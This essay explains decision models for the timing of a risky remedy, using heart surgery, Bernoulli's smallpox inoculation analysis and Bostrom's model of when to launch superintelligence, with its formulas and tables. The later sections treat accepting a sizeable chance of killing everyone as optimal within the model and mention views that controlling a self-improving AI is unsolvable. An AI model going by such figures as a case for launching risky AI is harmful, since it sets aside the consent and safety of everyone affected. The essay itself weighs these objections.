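# Operate now or wait for a safer method when the background death rate is high

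## The choice between acting now and waiting

Some conditions keep killing people until someone removes them, and the remedy can also kill. If the remedy is getting safer, the people who need it have to decide when to use it as well as whether to. For example, a surgeon offers a bypass operation to a patient whose advanced coronary artery disease will eventually kill her. The operation would carry blood around her blocked arteries, but some patients die during it. Surgeons improve every year, so the operation will be less dangerous next year than it is today.

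The patient can have the operation now, wait for a safer one, or refuse it for good. Waiting lowers her risk of dying from the operation but raises her risk of dying from the disease first. The difficulty is working out how much extra risk from the disease is worth accepting for a safer operation.

Suppose that patients with her disease die at a rate of 20% a year without the operation, and that those who survive it die at 5% a year, the ordinary rate for people her age. Suppose also that the operation kills 30% of patients today (far more than a real bypass does), and that this share falls by a tenth each year.

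### Death rates, one-off risks and expected years

The 20% is her background death rate, m0, the yearly chance of dying from the existing condition during the wait. The 5% is m1, the death rate after success. If a death rate stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. We can see why by imagining a ward that always holds 1,000 patients like her, with a new patient replacing each one who dies. At a rate of 0.20, 200 of them die each year. The ward accounts for 1,000 patient-years of life in that time, or five for every death, so the average patient survives five years. At a rate of 0.05, the same calculation gives twenty years.

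In symbols, the chance of being alive after t years at a constant rate m is e^(−mt), and the area under that curve, which is the average survival, is 1/m. (Strictly, then, a rate of 0.20 means an 18% chance of dying within the year and not 20%, because the group shrinks as the year goes on. At rates of a few per cent the difference hardly matters.)

Demographers use the reciprocal of the death rate to complete the end of a life table, where the records group everyone above some advanced age; *Adequate life-expectancy reconstruction for adult human mortality data* calls this the most common procedure. Doctors also use it, and call it DEALE ("declining exponential approximation of life expectancy"). In *Converting Evidence‐Based Summary of Findings Evidence Tables*, Hozo, Guyatt and Djulbegovic (2025) add the ordinary death rate for a patient's age and sex to the extra death rate from the disease,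 then take the reciprocal of the sum. The heart patient's death rate of 0.20 is likewise the sum of 0.05 for her age and 0.15 for her arteries, and a successful operation removes the 0.15.

The death rate can come from a survival curve. *Therapeutic Options in Docetaxel-Refractory Metastatic Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer*, a cost-effectiveness study of prostate cancer drugs, used the formula m = −ln(S)/t, where S is the fraction of patients alive after t years. If 67% of heart patients were alive two years after refusing surgery, the formula would give the 0.20 above.

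Under the Gompertz law, an adult's risk of dying rises with age, doubling at fixed intervals. Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2014) used this law to build a life-expectancy calculator in *Individualizing Life Expectancy Estimates for Older Adults Using the Gompertz Law*. According to Hozo and colleagues, assuming a constant death rate instead is an excellent shortcut for patients over 50 and errs by less than a year where the disease kills more than 10% of patients a year. For a 40-year-old whose disease kills under 5% a year, the estimate can fall short by as much as four years. Assuming a constant rate also leaves out the rise in danger between the first and third years of a wait.

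She runs the operation's 30% risk only once. This is the risk of acting, p, which starts at p0. The rate of safety progress, r, is the continuous yearly rate at which p falls. If p falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, because e^(−0.105) is about 0.90.

The usual way to compare a death rate with a one-off risk is by expected years of life, which is the sum of the years in each possible outcome multiplied by the chance of that outcome. Refusing the operation gives her five expected years. Having it now gives her a 70% chance of twenty years, or fourteen expected years. If she waits a year, she lives about 0.9 of a year on average in the meantime, has an 82% chance of reaching the operation, and then faces a 27% risk of dying from it. That comes to 12.9 expected years, so she should have the operation now.

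If the operation kills 60% of patients today instead of 30%, waiting a year becomes the better choice. Waiting is then worth 8.4 years, and acting now is worth eight. The disease and the pace of improvement are unchanged, but cutting the death rate by a tenth lowers it by six percentage points from 60% and by only three from 30%. A six-point drop is enough to outweigh the risk of another year with the disease.

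A 50% chance of twenty more years of life has the same expected value as ten years for certain, but many patients would not consider them equally good. Expected value is still the right place to start because it keeps the probabilities separate from such preferences, which can then be added explicitly.

### Risk that builds up and risk taken in one step

Writers on global catastrophes call the two kinds of danger state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk, or transition risk, comes from the move out of it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and illustrates state risk with asteroids, since one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. There is therefore always some reason to end a state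 risk early. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or wait, so the choice depends on whether delay makes the step safer.

People easily misjudge the comparison because a state risk looks small on any particular day. The heart patient's chance of dying today of her condition or her age is about 1 in 1,800, far below the operation's 30% risk. The daily chances add up to 18% after one year, 33% after two and 63% after five. They pass the operation's 30% after about 21 months.

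*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) models when to deploy AGI given this tradeoff, and points out that the same tradeoff arises outside AI. Developing some biological capability might briefly raise the risk of pandemics, then permanently lower it. A geoengineering project might end the danger from climate change, or cause a catastrophe if the engineers make mistakes. In each case, waiting longer means more exposure to the state risk but also more time to find and fix what could go wrong in the transition.

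Timing is a hard problem only when the operation is irreversible, waiting does steady harm, and the method is getting safer. These features distinguish the decision from ordinary choices under risk. If the patient could undo the operation, she would try it today and reverse it if it went badly. If the disease did her no harm while she waited, she would wait until the surgeons could improve no further. If the surgeons were not improving and death rates were constant, the best choice today would still be the best tomorrow, so she would only have to decide between having the operation now and never having it.

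Medicine has repeatedly faced a choice between using a dangerous treatment now and waiting for a safer one while the disease continues to do harm. Smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century killed some of the people it was meant to protect, and a transplant patient may wait for a better-matched organ or better drugs while the failing organ gets worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in virtually all intellectual work, as the same kind of choice. Ageing, disease and accidents kill about 170,000 people a day, or some 62 million a year. A superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, but launching it could kill everyone.

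| Symbol | Meaning | Heart patient | Superintelligence, in Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| m0 | Background death rate | 0.20 (5 years to live) | 0.025 (40 years to live) |
| m1 | Death rate after success | 0.05 (20 years to live) | about 0.0007 (1,400 years to live) |
| p0 | Risk of acting at the start | 30% | anything from 1% to 99% |
| r | Rate of safety progress | 0.105 (a 10% fall each year) | 0 to about 4.6 (no fall, up to a 99% fall each year) |

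The 1,400-year figure comes from the same reciprocal rule. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year, so someone who kept that rate forever would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Bostrom grants that there may be no single day on which anyone "launches" superintelligence, but assumes one to keep the structure of the problem clear. Others had already studied the timing question, but most of them, including Binder, asked what would best secure humanity's long-run survival, while Bostrom asked what would be best for the people alive now.

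### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of the AI companies had been using another comparison, Russian roulette. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* that even a safer kind of AI would amount to playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". In February 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on Earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

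Bostrom's paper opens by rejecting the comparison with Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play stays as healthy as before, whereas someone who declines heart surgery still has heart disease. The same risk of death can therefore be worth taking in one case and not in the other. One bullet in six chambers gives a risk of about 17%. On the figures above, an operation with that risk raises the heart patient's expected survival from five years to almost seventeen. A healthy woman of the same age, who can expect to live another twenty years, would reduce that to almost seventeen by playing and get nothing in return.

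The surgical comparison is better on that point, and anyone who argues for delay has to count the deaths during it. Hunt and Yampolskiy wrote that there is no hurry to develop superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with 170,000 deaths a day if superintelligence could prevent most of them. Their stronger claim is about p and r. They hold that controlling a self-improving AI is an unsolvable problem, so research can make the operation somewhat less deadly but never acceptably safe. The surgical comparison can include this claim as the case of a patient whose surgeons kill nearly everyone and are hardly improving.

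Bostrom's wording varies on how much follows from the comparison. One version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says it becomes "clear" that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the version posted for discussion online says "plausible". "Plausible" is the right word, because the conclusion depends on guesses about m1, p and r, whose values can't be found in a life table.

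The sharpest disagreement in that discussion was over who would be put at risk. A failed bypass kills one patient, while a failed launch would kill everyone, including people who wanted no part in it, and prevent any later generations. Calculations of expected years of life don't capture this difference. If a thousand patients each have a separate operation with a 30% risk of death, about 300 die and 700 recover. If all thousand depend on a single operation with the same risk, the expected number of deaths is still 300, but there is a 30% chance that nobody survives. Bostrom replied that the paper is deliberately limited to the interests of existing people, a stance he does not endorse as the whole of ethics. His earlier work found that very long delays can be best when future people are also counted.

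Because everyone would share the same fate, the comparison with surgery also fails for a reason unrelated to ethics. Surgery gets safer largely because surgeons learn from the patients they lose. After a launch that killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn, so safety progress has to come entirely from research and tests short of an actual launch. A heart patient can look up how fast bypass mortality has fallen, but there is no such record for estimating r, the rate of safety progress, for superintelligence.

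Other commenters complained that the model leaves out some possible outcomes. One argued that an AI obedient to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. In the model, a failed launch counts as zero further years of life, the lowest possible score. Several others pointed to different treatments, such as longevity medicine without superintelligence, or cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, though he thought cryonics faced formidable social obstacles. In the patient's terms, a drug that slows the disease lowers m0, so each year of waiting carries less risk of death.

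One of Häggström's (2026) objections in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom leaves out consent. Häggström asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Russell's complaint was similar, since it was as much about who decides to take the risk as about how large the risk is. Estimates of the four quantities can't settle who may decide. They can only help whoever does decide understand what they would be choosing.

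A decision-maker should first compare acting today with never acting, because that comparison needs the least information, only m0, m1 and p. If acting today is worse but the risk is falling, that is a reason to wait and not yet a reason to give up the remedy. If acting today is better, the next question is whether waiting would be better still, which requires r and a formula for the waiting time. Because the result depends on the inputs, the next step is to measure the death rate during the wait and how fast the method is really improving. Any date the formula gives is provisional and should be replaced by a rule for responding to new evidence. Value judgements come after that, once the decision-maker can see how much each one changes the answer. They include how much to prefer sooner or better years, how much risk to bear, whose lives to count and whose consent to seek. For AI, there is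 also the question of whether anyone can carry out the chosen delay, since rivals may not wait and a pause may never end.

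## Testing whether acting beats never acting

The heart patient can expect to live five more years without the operation and twenty if she survives it. If her risk of dying from the operation is p, having it today gives her (1 − p) × 20 expected years. That is more than five whenever p is below 75%, so at any risk below that, having the operation today is better than never having it.

With constant death rates, acting now beats never acting if

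(1 − p)/m1 > 1/m0, or p < 1 − m1/m0.

The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of the death rates, so a patient who expects to live two years without the remedy and eight if it succeeds has the same 75% break-even risk. When death rates change with age, life expectancy is no longer one divided by the rate, but acting still beats never acting if p < 1 − E0/E1, where E0 is life expectancy without the remedy and E1 is life expectancy after it succeeds.

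The years before and after the operation may also differ in quality. If q0 and q1 are the values of a year before and after success, the test becomes

p < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0).

A patient who values a year with heart disease at 0.6 of a healthy year, and a year after surgery at 0.9, should accept a risk of up to 83% instead of 75%.

Bostrom considers two cases for superintelligence. In the first, people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that risk, a person trades 40 years for roughly a 3% chance of 1,400. In the second, ageing somehow remains untreated and success adds only 20 years, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

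The 97% therefore depends almost entirely on how long people would live after a success, which nobody has observed. A life expectancy of 100 years would give 60%, and 400 years would give 90%. Doubling the quality of life after success raises the 33% to 67% but the 97% only to 98.6%. Doubts about a cure for ageing lower the threshold less than one might think. Someone who gives the 1,400 years one chance in ten, and otherwise expects 60, has an average of 194 years to gain and a break-even risk of 79%. Few people would feel that a one-in-ten chance of a cure for ageing justified such a gamble, which is a reason to look harder at expected years as a measure. (Whether anyone may impose the gamble on people who refuse it is a separate, moral question.)

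### Bernoulli's calculation for smallpox

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician with a medical degree, applied this test to smallpox inoculation in 1760. An inoculator put material from a smallpox pustule into a healthy person's skin. Most people had a mild case and were then immune for life, but some died. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the English ambassador in Constantinople, had introduced the practice to England in 1721, but France was reluctant to adopt it. As Dietz and Heesterbeek recount in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (2002), the French scientist Charles-Marie de La Condamine, who campaigned for inoculation, sent Bernoulli data on its safety and smallpox deaths. La Condamine also read Bernoulli's memoir to the Paris Academy of Sciences that spring.

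*An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) gives most of Bernoulli's memoir in English with a modern commentary. Bernoulli started from the astronomer Edmund Halley's life table for Breslau, which follows 1,000 one-year-olds until old age. Halley had not given the number of births, so Bernoulli assumed 1,300. Lists of deaths from several cities suggested that smallpox killed about a thirteenth of each generation and about an eighth of those who caught it.

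No list gave the victims' ages, so Bernoulli had to make assumptions. He supposed that each year one in eight of the people who had never had smallpox caught it, that one case in eight was fatal at any age, and that survivors never caught it again. Let N be the number of people alive at age x, S the number of them who have not had smallpox, and μ the death rate from all other causes. Then

dS/dx = −S/8 − μS

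dN/dx = −S/64 − μN.

The 64 appears because an eighth of those who catch the disease die of it. Eliminating μ gives

S/N = 8/(7e^(x/8) + 1).

At age five this fraction is 57%, so 416 of the 732 children still alive had not yet had smallpox. Bernoulli then calculated year by year that smallpox would kill 98 of the original 1,300 by age 24 and about three afterwards, or one in thirteen of the generation. The agreement with the city lists is not an independent check, because Bernoulli probably tried several infection rates and kept the one that fitted them (Bacaër, 2011, *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics*).

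Without smallpox, life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months (E0) to 29 years 9 months (E1). The break-even risk for inoculating newborns is therefore 1 − E0/E1, or 10.6%, which Bernoulli wrote as 100 deaths in 943. This is lower than the death rate among smallpox patients, one in eight, which he remarked one might have expected. It is lower because children who die of smallpox live for some years first, and a fatal inoculation at birth would take those years too.

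The real risk of dying from inoculation was far below the break-even level. In *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, an article for general readers, Bernoulli cited a London hospital that had lost one of 593 inoculated patients over four years. In the memoir he took one death in 200 as the worst case, which is a twentieth of the break-even level. That risk shortens average life by less than two months and leaves a gain of three years.

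The risk of inoculation depended heavily on who performed it. *Nouvelles réflexions sur la pratique*, a French treatise of the period, reports 13 deaths among 384 people inoculated in one small English town, or 3.4%. It cites more than 9,000 inoculations in Essex as proof that, with a good method, thousands could be inoculated without a death. Even the bad method passed Bernoulli's test, since 3.4% is well below 10.6%, but anyone who could get the good method should have chosen that instead.

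Inoculation also put other people at risk, because an inoculated person could pass on smallpox. Bernoulli accepted that inoculating everyone would cause 13 infections for every 8 that occurred naturally. He estimated that each inoculated case would be 13 times milder and a quarter as contagious, which made natural smallpox 32 times as dangerous. He based that estimate on inoculated patients having fewer pustules, and it is much weaker than his calculation from the life table.

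The article for general readers also contains an imaginary case close to Bostrom's. Bernoulli divided all mortality into fourteen equally deadly classes of disease and supposed that each had its own inoculation, which killed one person in a hundred. Someone who took all fourteen would have an 87% chance (0.99^14) of surviving them and would then live to the natural limit of old age. The inoculations would kill the other 13%, about half the share that ordinary diseases already killed in the first year of life.

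### D'Alembert's objections

The mathematician Jean d'Alembert criticised the memoir before the Academy in November 1760. His criticism appeared in print in 1761, five years before the memoir did. Bernoulli complained to Leonhard Euler of "the enormous platitudes of the great d'Alembert".

D'Alembert rightly doubted Bernoulli's assumption that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it were the same at every age. Using later records from The Hague and Verona, Dietz and Heesterbeek found that the risk of infection peaked at around age seven and that the disease was least deadly at around fifteen. D'Alembert also devised a method that needs neither assumption, only the smallpox death rate at each age. Dietz and Heesterbeek consider many of his criticisms unreasonable, but they find this method more widely applicable than Bernoulli's because it works for any cause of death. D'Alembert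 also argued that nobody could settle the value of inoculation until records of those death rates existed. The French history *Daniel Bernoulli et l'inoculation de la variole (1760)* (2024) calls this a little exaggerated. The margin in Bernoulli's result was wide enough that large errors in the data would not have overturned it.

D'Alembert's more lasting objection was that the risk and the reward of inoculation are different kinds of thing, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. In *On the Duration of Life*, he argued that an inoculated person risks death within a month or even a fortnight, while the reward is a few extra years at the end of life, when infirmity makes them worth less. He thought nobody knew how much of that reward would make up for a given risk.

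D'Alembert used a one in 300 risk of dying from inoculation as an example. For a newborn expected to live 26 years 7 months, that risk is an expected loss of about 32 days, against an expected gain of more than three years. Inoculation would be the worse choice only if a year lost now counted at least about 35 times as much as a year gained later.

The three-year gain is an average over all 1,300 newborns. Preventing smallpox saves 101 of them, who live about forty years longer on average, and adds nothing to the lives of the rest. By Bernoulli's table, half of the smallpox deaths come before the age of four and a half, so most of the extra years begin in childhood rather than at the end of life.

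His objection is much stronger when the immediate risk is large. D'Alembert imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the others live for 100 years, or 1,000. The average is 50 or 500 years, more than most people can expect, but he doubted that anyone would buy a ticket. Bostrom's break-even case is a more extreme lottery, with a 97% chance of immediate death and a prize of 1,400 years. D'Alembert also rejected the general rule behind such averages. In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, he denied that an even chance of 1,000 écus equalled a 1-in-2,000 chance of 1,000,000, although both are worth 500 on average.

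He also pointed out that there was more than one way to average a lifetime. The mean life of a newborn in Halley's table was about 26 years, but half of all newborns, by the naturalist Buffon's figures, were dead by about eight. The choice of average does not change the verdict on inoculation, because ending smallpox would raise the median age at death from 11 years 5 months to 24 years 3 months. It matters much more for superintelligence. If people wanted to maximise the median instead of the mean, the break-even risk in Bostrom's first case would fall from 97% to about 49%, because no gain in the survivors' lifespans can raise the median if more than half of people die at once. D'Alembert did not recommend the median, which he thought also had absurd consequences. If half a group died today and the other half lived for a century, the median would be zero.

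Later writers have mostly kept the calculation and changed what goes into it. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for a preference for earlier years and for the diminishing value of extra ones, both of which address complaints d'Alembert made. *Modeling public policy decisions* (Colombo and Cevolani, 2023) still uses the dispute to examine the role of probability and cost-benefit analysis in government decisions. D'Alembert was right that expected years can't settle every choice of this kind, but inoculation was an easy case, and he supported it himself.

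### What waiting for the vaccine would have cost

A much safer method eventually arrived. The English doctor Edward Jenner introduced vaccination with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, in 1796 and published his results in 1798. Cowpox protected people against smallpox with almost none of the danger.

Suppose the parents of a child born in 1760 had refused inoculation and waited for something better. The choices compare as follows, using Bernoulli's figures and treating the vaccine as risk-free.

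| Choice for 1,300 children born in 1760 | Deaths from smallpox or inoculation | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect them | 101 | 26 years 7 months |
| Wait for the vaccine of 1796 | about 100 | 26 years 7 months |
| Inoculate at birth, at a risk of 1 in 200 | 6 or 7 | 29 years 7 months |
| Give a risk-free vaccine at birth | 0 | 29 years 9 months |

Waiting would have been almost as bad as never acting, because nearly everyone in the group who was going to die of smallpox would have done so by the age of 36. The wait would have reduced life expectancy by three years, while a perfectly safe method at birth would have increased it by only two months compared with inoculation.

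Most of that damage would have come early. A child who has not had smallpox has about one chance in 64 of dying from it within a year, so after about four months of waiting, the risk of death from smallpox equals a one-in-200 risk of death from inoculation. At the London hospital's lower inoculation death rate, the two risks are equal after about 40 days. Even parents who knew a safe vaccine was coming should have waited only if it was due within a few months.

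In 1760, nobody knew whether or when a vaccine would come. Parents who inoculated their children were right to do so because the risk was small beside that of smallpox and they had no reason to expect a safe vaccine within months. Their decision would still have been sound if one had appeared the following week instead of 36 years later, with Jenner. Similarly, a child's lucky escape from smallpox doesn't show that its parents were right to refuse inoculation. The risk also fell without a new discovery, since inoculation itself became safer and simpler during the century, as Eriksen notes in *Cure or Protection?* (2013).

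### Why passing the test is not a reason to act now

The answer from Bernoulli's figures changes if inoculation is more dangerous. If it had killed 10% of newborns, just below the break-even risk of 10.6%, inoculating at once would still have been slightly better than never inoculating. But if parents had known that a safe vaccine was ten years away, waiting for it would have been better than either. Only about 9% of children would have died of smallpox in those ten years, even if nothing else had killed them first, and those deaths would have come later than deaths from inoculation at birth.

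The heart patient is in the same position if her operation kills 60% of patients today. That risk is below her 75% threshold, but waiting a year is the better choice, so she loses about five months of expected life if she takes the threshold as advice to have the operation now.

An operation that fails the test today may still be worth having later. If it kills 80% of patients today, having it now gives her an expected four years, compared with five if she never has it. But if the risk falls by a tenth each year, it drops below the break-even level of 75% in about seven months. If she plans to have the operation in a year, when the risk is 72%, she can expect about 5.5 years in total, more than if she has it today or never.

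People can misread the 97% in the same way, as the level of risk at which Bostrom would launch. He calls the choice between launching now and never launching a simplification, then asks how long to wait. In his first case, launching at once with a 50% risk of killing everyone gives 700 expected years of life. If a year of safety work would cut the risk to 45%, launching a year later gives about 752, after allowing for the people who die during the wait. Both figures are far above the 40 years expected without superintelligence, so comparing each with never launching cannot show which date is better.

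## Calculating how long to wait

Launching after one year of safety work gave 752 expected years of life, compared with 700 for launching immediately. A second or third year of work might add more. To find the best launch date, we need a formula for the expected years of life at any launch date, and then the date that maximizes it. Bostrom gives both in an appendix but leaves out most of the steps between them, which are short and make it clear which quantities matter.

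### Expected years for any date

If the launch comes after t years, the risk of acting has by then fallen from p0 to

p(t) = p0 e^(−rt).

Each person's expected years have two parts. During the wait people die at the rate m0, and the average time a person lives before the launch date is (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0. The chance of still being alive on that date is e^(−m0 t). Anyone who is alive then survives the launch with probability 1 − p(t), and can expect another 1/m1 years. Adding the two parts gives

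E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1.

At t = 0 this is (1 − p0)/m1, the value of acting today. As t grows, it approaches 1/m0, the value of never acting. The best date to act is often somewhere in between. Every year of life has equal weight in the formula, however late or pleasant it is.

Most people think of progress as a percentage fall per year, g, which has to be converted with r = −ln(1 − g). Skipping the conversion makes little difference for a 10% fall. But for a 90% fall, r is 2.30, and using 0.90 instead would make the calculated wait almost twice as long as it should be.

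### The risk at which waiting stops paying

Suppose that everyone waits a moment longer. The people who are alive live through that moment, which adds to the first part of E(t) at the rate e^(−m0 t). The second part changes for two reasons. Some people die before the launch, which lowers it at the rate m0 e^(−m0 t) (1 − p)/m1. The launch also becomes safer, because p falls at the rate rp, and this raises it at the rate e^(−m0 t) rp/m1. Together,

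E′(t) = e^(−m0 t) [1 − m0(1 − p)/m1 + rp/m1].

At the best date the bracket is zero. Multiplying it by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

m1 − m0(1 − p) + rp = 0

p(m0 + r) = m0 − m1

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

This is the acting threshold. As long as the risk is above p*, the bracket is positive and waiting adds expected years. Below p*, waiting takes them away. Because the risk only ever falls, it crosses the threshold once, and E(t) has a single peak. Solving p0 e^(−rt) = p* for the date of the crossing gives

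t* = (1/r) ln(p0/p*).

If the risk is already at or below the threshold, the logarithm is zero or negative and the best wait is zero.

One should wait as long as a year of safety progress saves more lives than are lost to background deaths by waiting. Take 1,000 people with a background death rate of 2.5% and a risk of acting that falls by 10% a year. If the risk is now 50%, an immediate launch would kill 500 of them, and another year of research would save about 50 of those. About 25 people would die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting loses only 12 or 13 lives and is clearly worth it.

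When the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year of research saves roughly 20 people, but roughly 20 who would have survived the launch die of background causes during that year, so waiting longer gains nothing. (The m1 in the formula corrects slightly for the fact that people who survive the launch also die eventually.) *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* balances the same two rates, with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of the individual's risk of death.

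The threshold has a simple relation to the break-even risk, 1 − m1/m0:

p* = (1 − m1/m0) × m0/(m0 + r).

While the method is improving, the second factor is below one, so the acting threshold is lower than the break-even risk. The threshold equals the break-even risk only when progress has stopped. For the heart patient, the break-even risk is 75% and the second factor is 0.20/0.305, so her acting threshold is 49%.

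If the operation kills 30% of patients, she should have it now. If it kills 60%, she should wait about 1.9 years, which raises her expected survival from 8 years to 8.5. If it kills 80%, she should wait about 4.6 years. She can then expect to live 7.1 years in all, about two more than if she never has the operation.

### Forty years to live and a 50% risk

With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, m0 is 0.025 and m1 is about 0.0007. Suppose that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that this risk falls by 10% a year. Then

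p* = (0.02500 − 0.00071)/(0.02500 + 0.10536) = 0.186

t* = (1/0.10536) × ln(0.500/0.186) = 9.4 years.

This wait matches the one in Bostrom's table of optimal delays. Putting it back into E(t) gives 910 expected years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. About 21% of people die during the wait, and the launch then has a 19% risk of failure. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 64%, up from 50% if the launch is immediate.

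The curve is very flat near its peak. Any wait shorter than about 28 years gives more expected years than launching at once. Waits of five and 15 years both give 875 expected years, so launching about five years before or after the best date lowers the total by less than 4%. But the risk at launch falls from 30% after five years to 10% after 15. People who have another reason to want a safer launch, such as concern for later generations, can therefore have one while giving up little of their own expected lifespan.

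A commenter in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper made a similar calculation for a starting risk of 20%. The best wait is then eight months, which gives 1,120 expected years. Waiting 11 years instead reduces the expected years by a tenth and, by the formula for p(t), lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Because a delay of ten years makes such a small difference to the expected years, calculating t* to a second decimal place adds very little.

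The recommended delay gets shorter as time passes, because the risk of acting falls towards a fixed threshold. In the base case, the risk is 45% after one year and the formula gives 8.4 more years, exactly one less than before. Another commenter worried that the wait would never end, because if the formula gives a delay of three years today, and people next year still have 40 years to live, it seems that it will give three years again. The worry is justified only if the expected progress doesn't happen, in which case the date for acting keeps receding until someone revises r.

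The best wait depends strongly on the background death rate. With ten years left to live instead of 40, m0 is 0.10 and the threshold rises to 48%. The best wait shrinks from 9.4 years to about four months, which adds less than a year to the 700 expected from an immediate launch. With 20 years left, the best wait is 4.3 years, and with 100 years left it is 17. The waits for 10, 20 and 100 years are not in Bostrom's tables, but they follow from the same formula.

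Life expectancy after a success has little effect on how long to wait. Bostrom told a commenter that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary. The commenter was wrong to complain that a million or a billion years would make the model favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. As m1 shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises only to m0/(m0 + r), which is 19.2% in the base case, and the wait falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. A much longer life expectancy increases the loss from dying during the wait, but it increases the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion.

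The best wait changes more when people have little to gain from a success. If they could expect to live only 100 years after a success, the best wait would be 14 years, and if they could expect only 60, it would be almost 20. The years lived during the wait are then a sizeable part of everything a person has to gain, so there is less reason to hurry.

### Why very slow and very fast progress both favour acting early

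Faster safety progress can make the best waiting time either longer or shorter. The table keeps the starting risk at 50% and changes only the speed of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | r | Acting threshold, p* | Best wait | Share who die during the wait | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | none | none | 700 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 32% | 8.8 years | 20% | 774 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years | 21% | 910 |
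| 20% | 0.223 | 9.8% | 7.3 years | 17% | 1,059 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 9% | 1,231 |
| 90% | 2.303 | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 4% | 1,330 |

Bostrom gives the waits for 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%, and the formula reproduces them. The 5% and 20% rows and the last two columns are additional calculations from the same model.

If research cuts the operation's risk by 1% a year, waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents. Ten years of research would lower the risk from 50% to 45%, but 22% of people would die in that time. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, it falls to 0.5% after two years. A third year could then save at most five people in 1,000, while about 25 would die waiting. Long waits are best at rates in between, where each year of research saves more people than die waiting, and continues to do so for many years.

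Faster progress (a higher r) lowers p*, which makes it worth waiting for a safer launch, but it also brings the risk down to any given level sooner. With a 50% starting risk, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 2.3% a year. As the rate rises above that, the best wait lengthens quickly, peaks at about 9.6 years when the risk falls by around 7.5% a year, and then shortens.

Two groups could therefore agree to launch within two years but disagree sharply about how dangerous it would be. One might accept a 50% risk of killing everyone because progress is very slow and it has concluded that research won't help in time, while the other might face a risk of 1% because progress is very fast.

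The rise and fall should also appear in the column of Bostrom's table for a starting risk of 95%, but a misprint hides it. For a yearly fall of 1%, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%. The formula gives about 31.4 years, as one commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated. With this correction, the waits for yearly falls of 0.1, 1 and 10% are 16.9, 31.4 and 15.5 years. The other 48 entries in the table agree with the formula.

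This pattern does not hold if the starting risk is above the break-even risk of 97%. Acting now is then worse than never acting, so slow progress gives no reason to act early. At a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 36 years if it falls by 1% and 58 years if it falls by 0.1%. With no progress, the best choice is never to act. Any steady fall, however slow, eventually brings the risk below the break-even level, but in the slowest of these cases the plan is worth only 12 years more than the 40 years people would have without it.

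### Starting from a 90% risk

The gain from choosing the right date is largest when the remedy is very dangerous at first. Suppose launching today has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and the risk again falls by 10% a year. The formula gives a wait of 14.9 years. The other figures below also come from the formulas for E(t) and p(t), because Bostrom's table has no column for 90%.

| Choice | Share still alive at launch | Risk of acting at launch | Expected years |
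|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | no launch | no launch | 40 |
| Launch now | 100% | 90% | 140 |
| Launch after 5 years | 88% | 53% | 584 |
| Launch after 15 years | 69% | 19% | 796 |
| Launch after 30 years | 47% | 4% | 657 |

A 90% risk is below the break-even level, but launching now instead of after 15 years would lose more than 650 expected years. Almost a third of people die during the wait, which is terrible, but a launch today would kill nine in ten.

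The risk at launch is 19%, the same as when the starting risk was 50%, because the formula for p* does not include the starting risk. The starting risk only determines how long the method takes to become safe enough, and raising it from 50% to 90% adds less than six years. People who disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be today can therefore agree on how safe it must become, provided they agree on the death rates and the speed of progress.

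The threshold, a 19% chance of killing everyone, may still seem shockingly high. It is slightly worse than the odds in one round of Russian roulette. Launching at that risk is best in this model because the model counts only the expected remaining years of life of people now alive, and another year of research would reduce the risk too little to make up for a year of deaths.

### What changes if the assumptions fail

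Bostrom presents this as a simple model that assumes constant death rates, a single launch, a known risk and steady safety progress. Each assumption is doubtful, and they do not all bias the calculated wait in the same direction. Bostrom relaxes several of them later in the paper.

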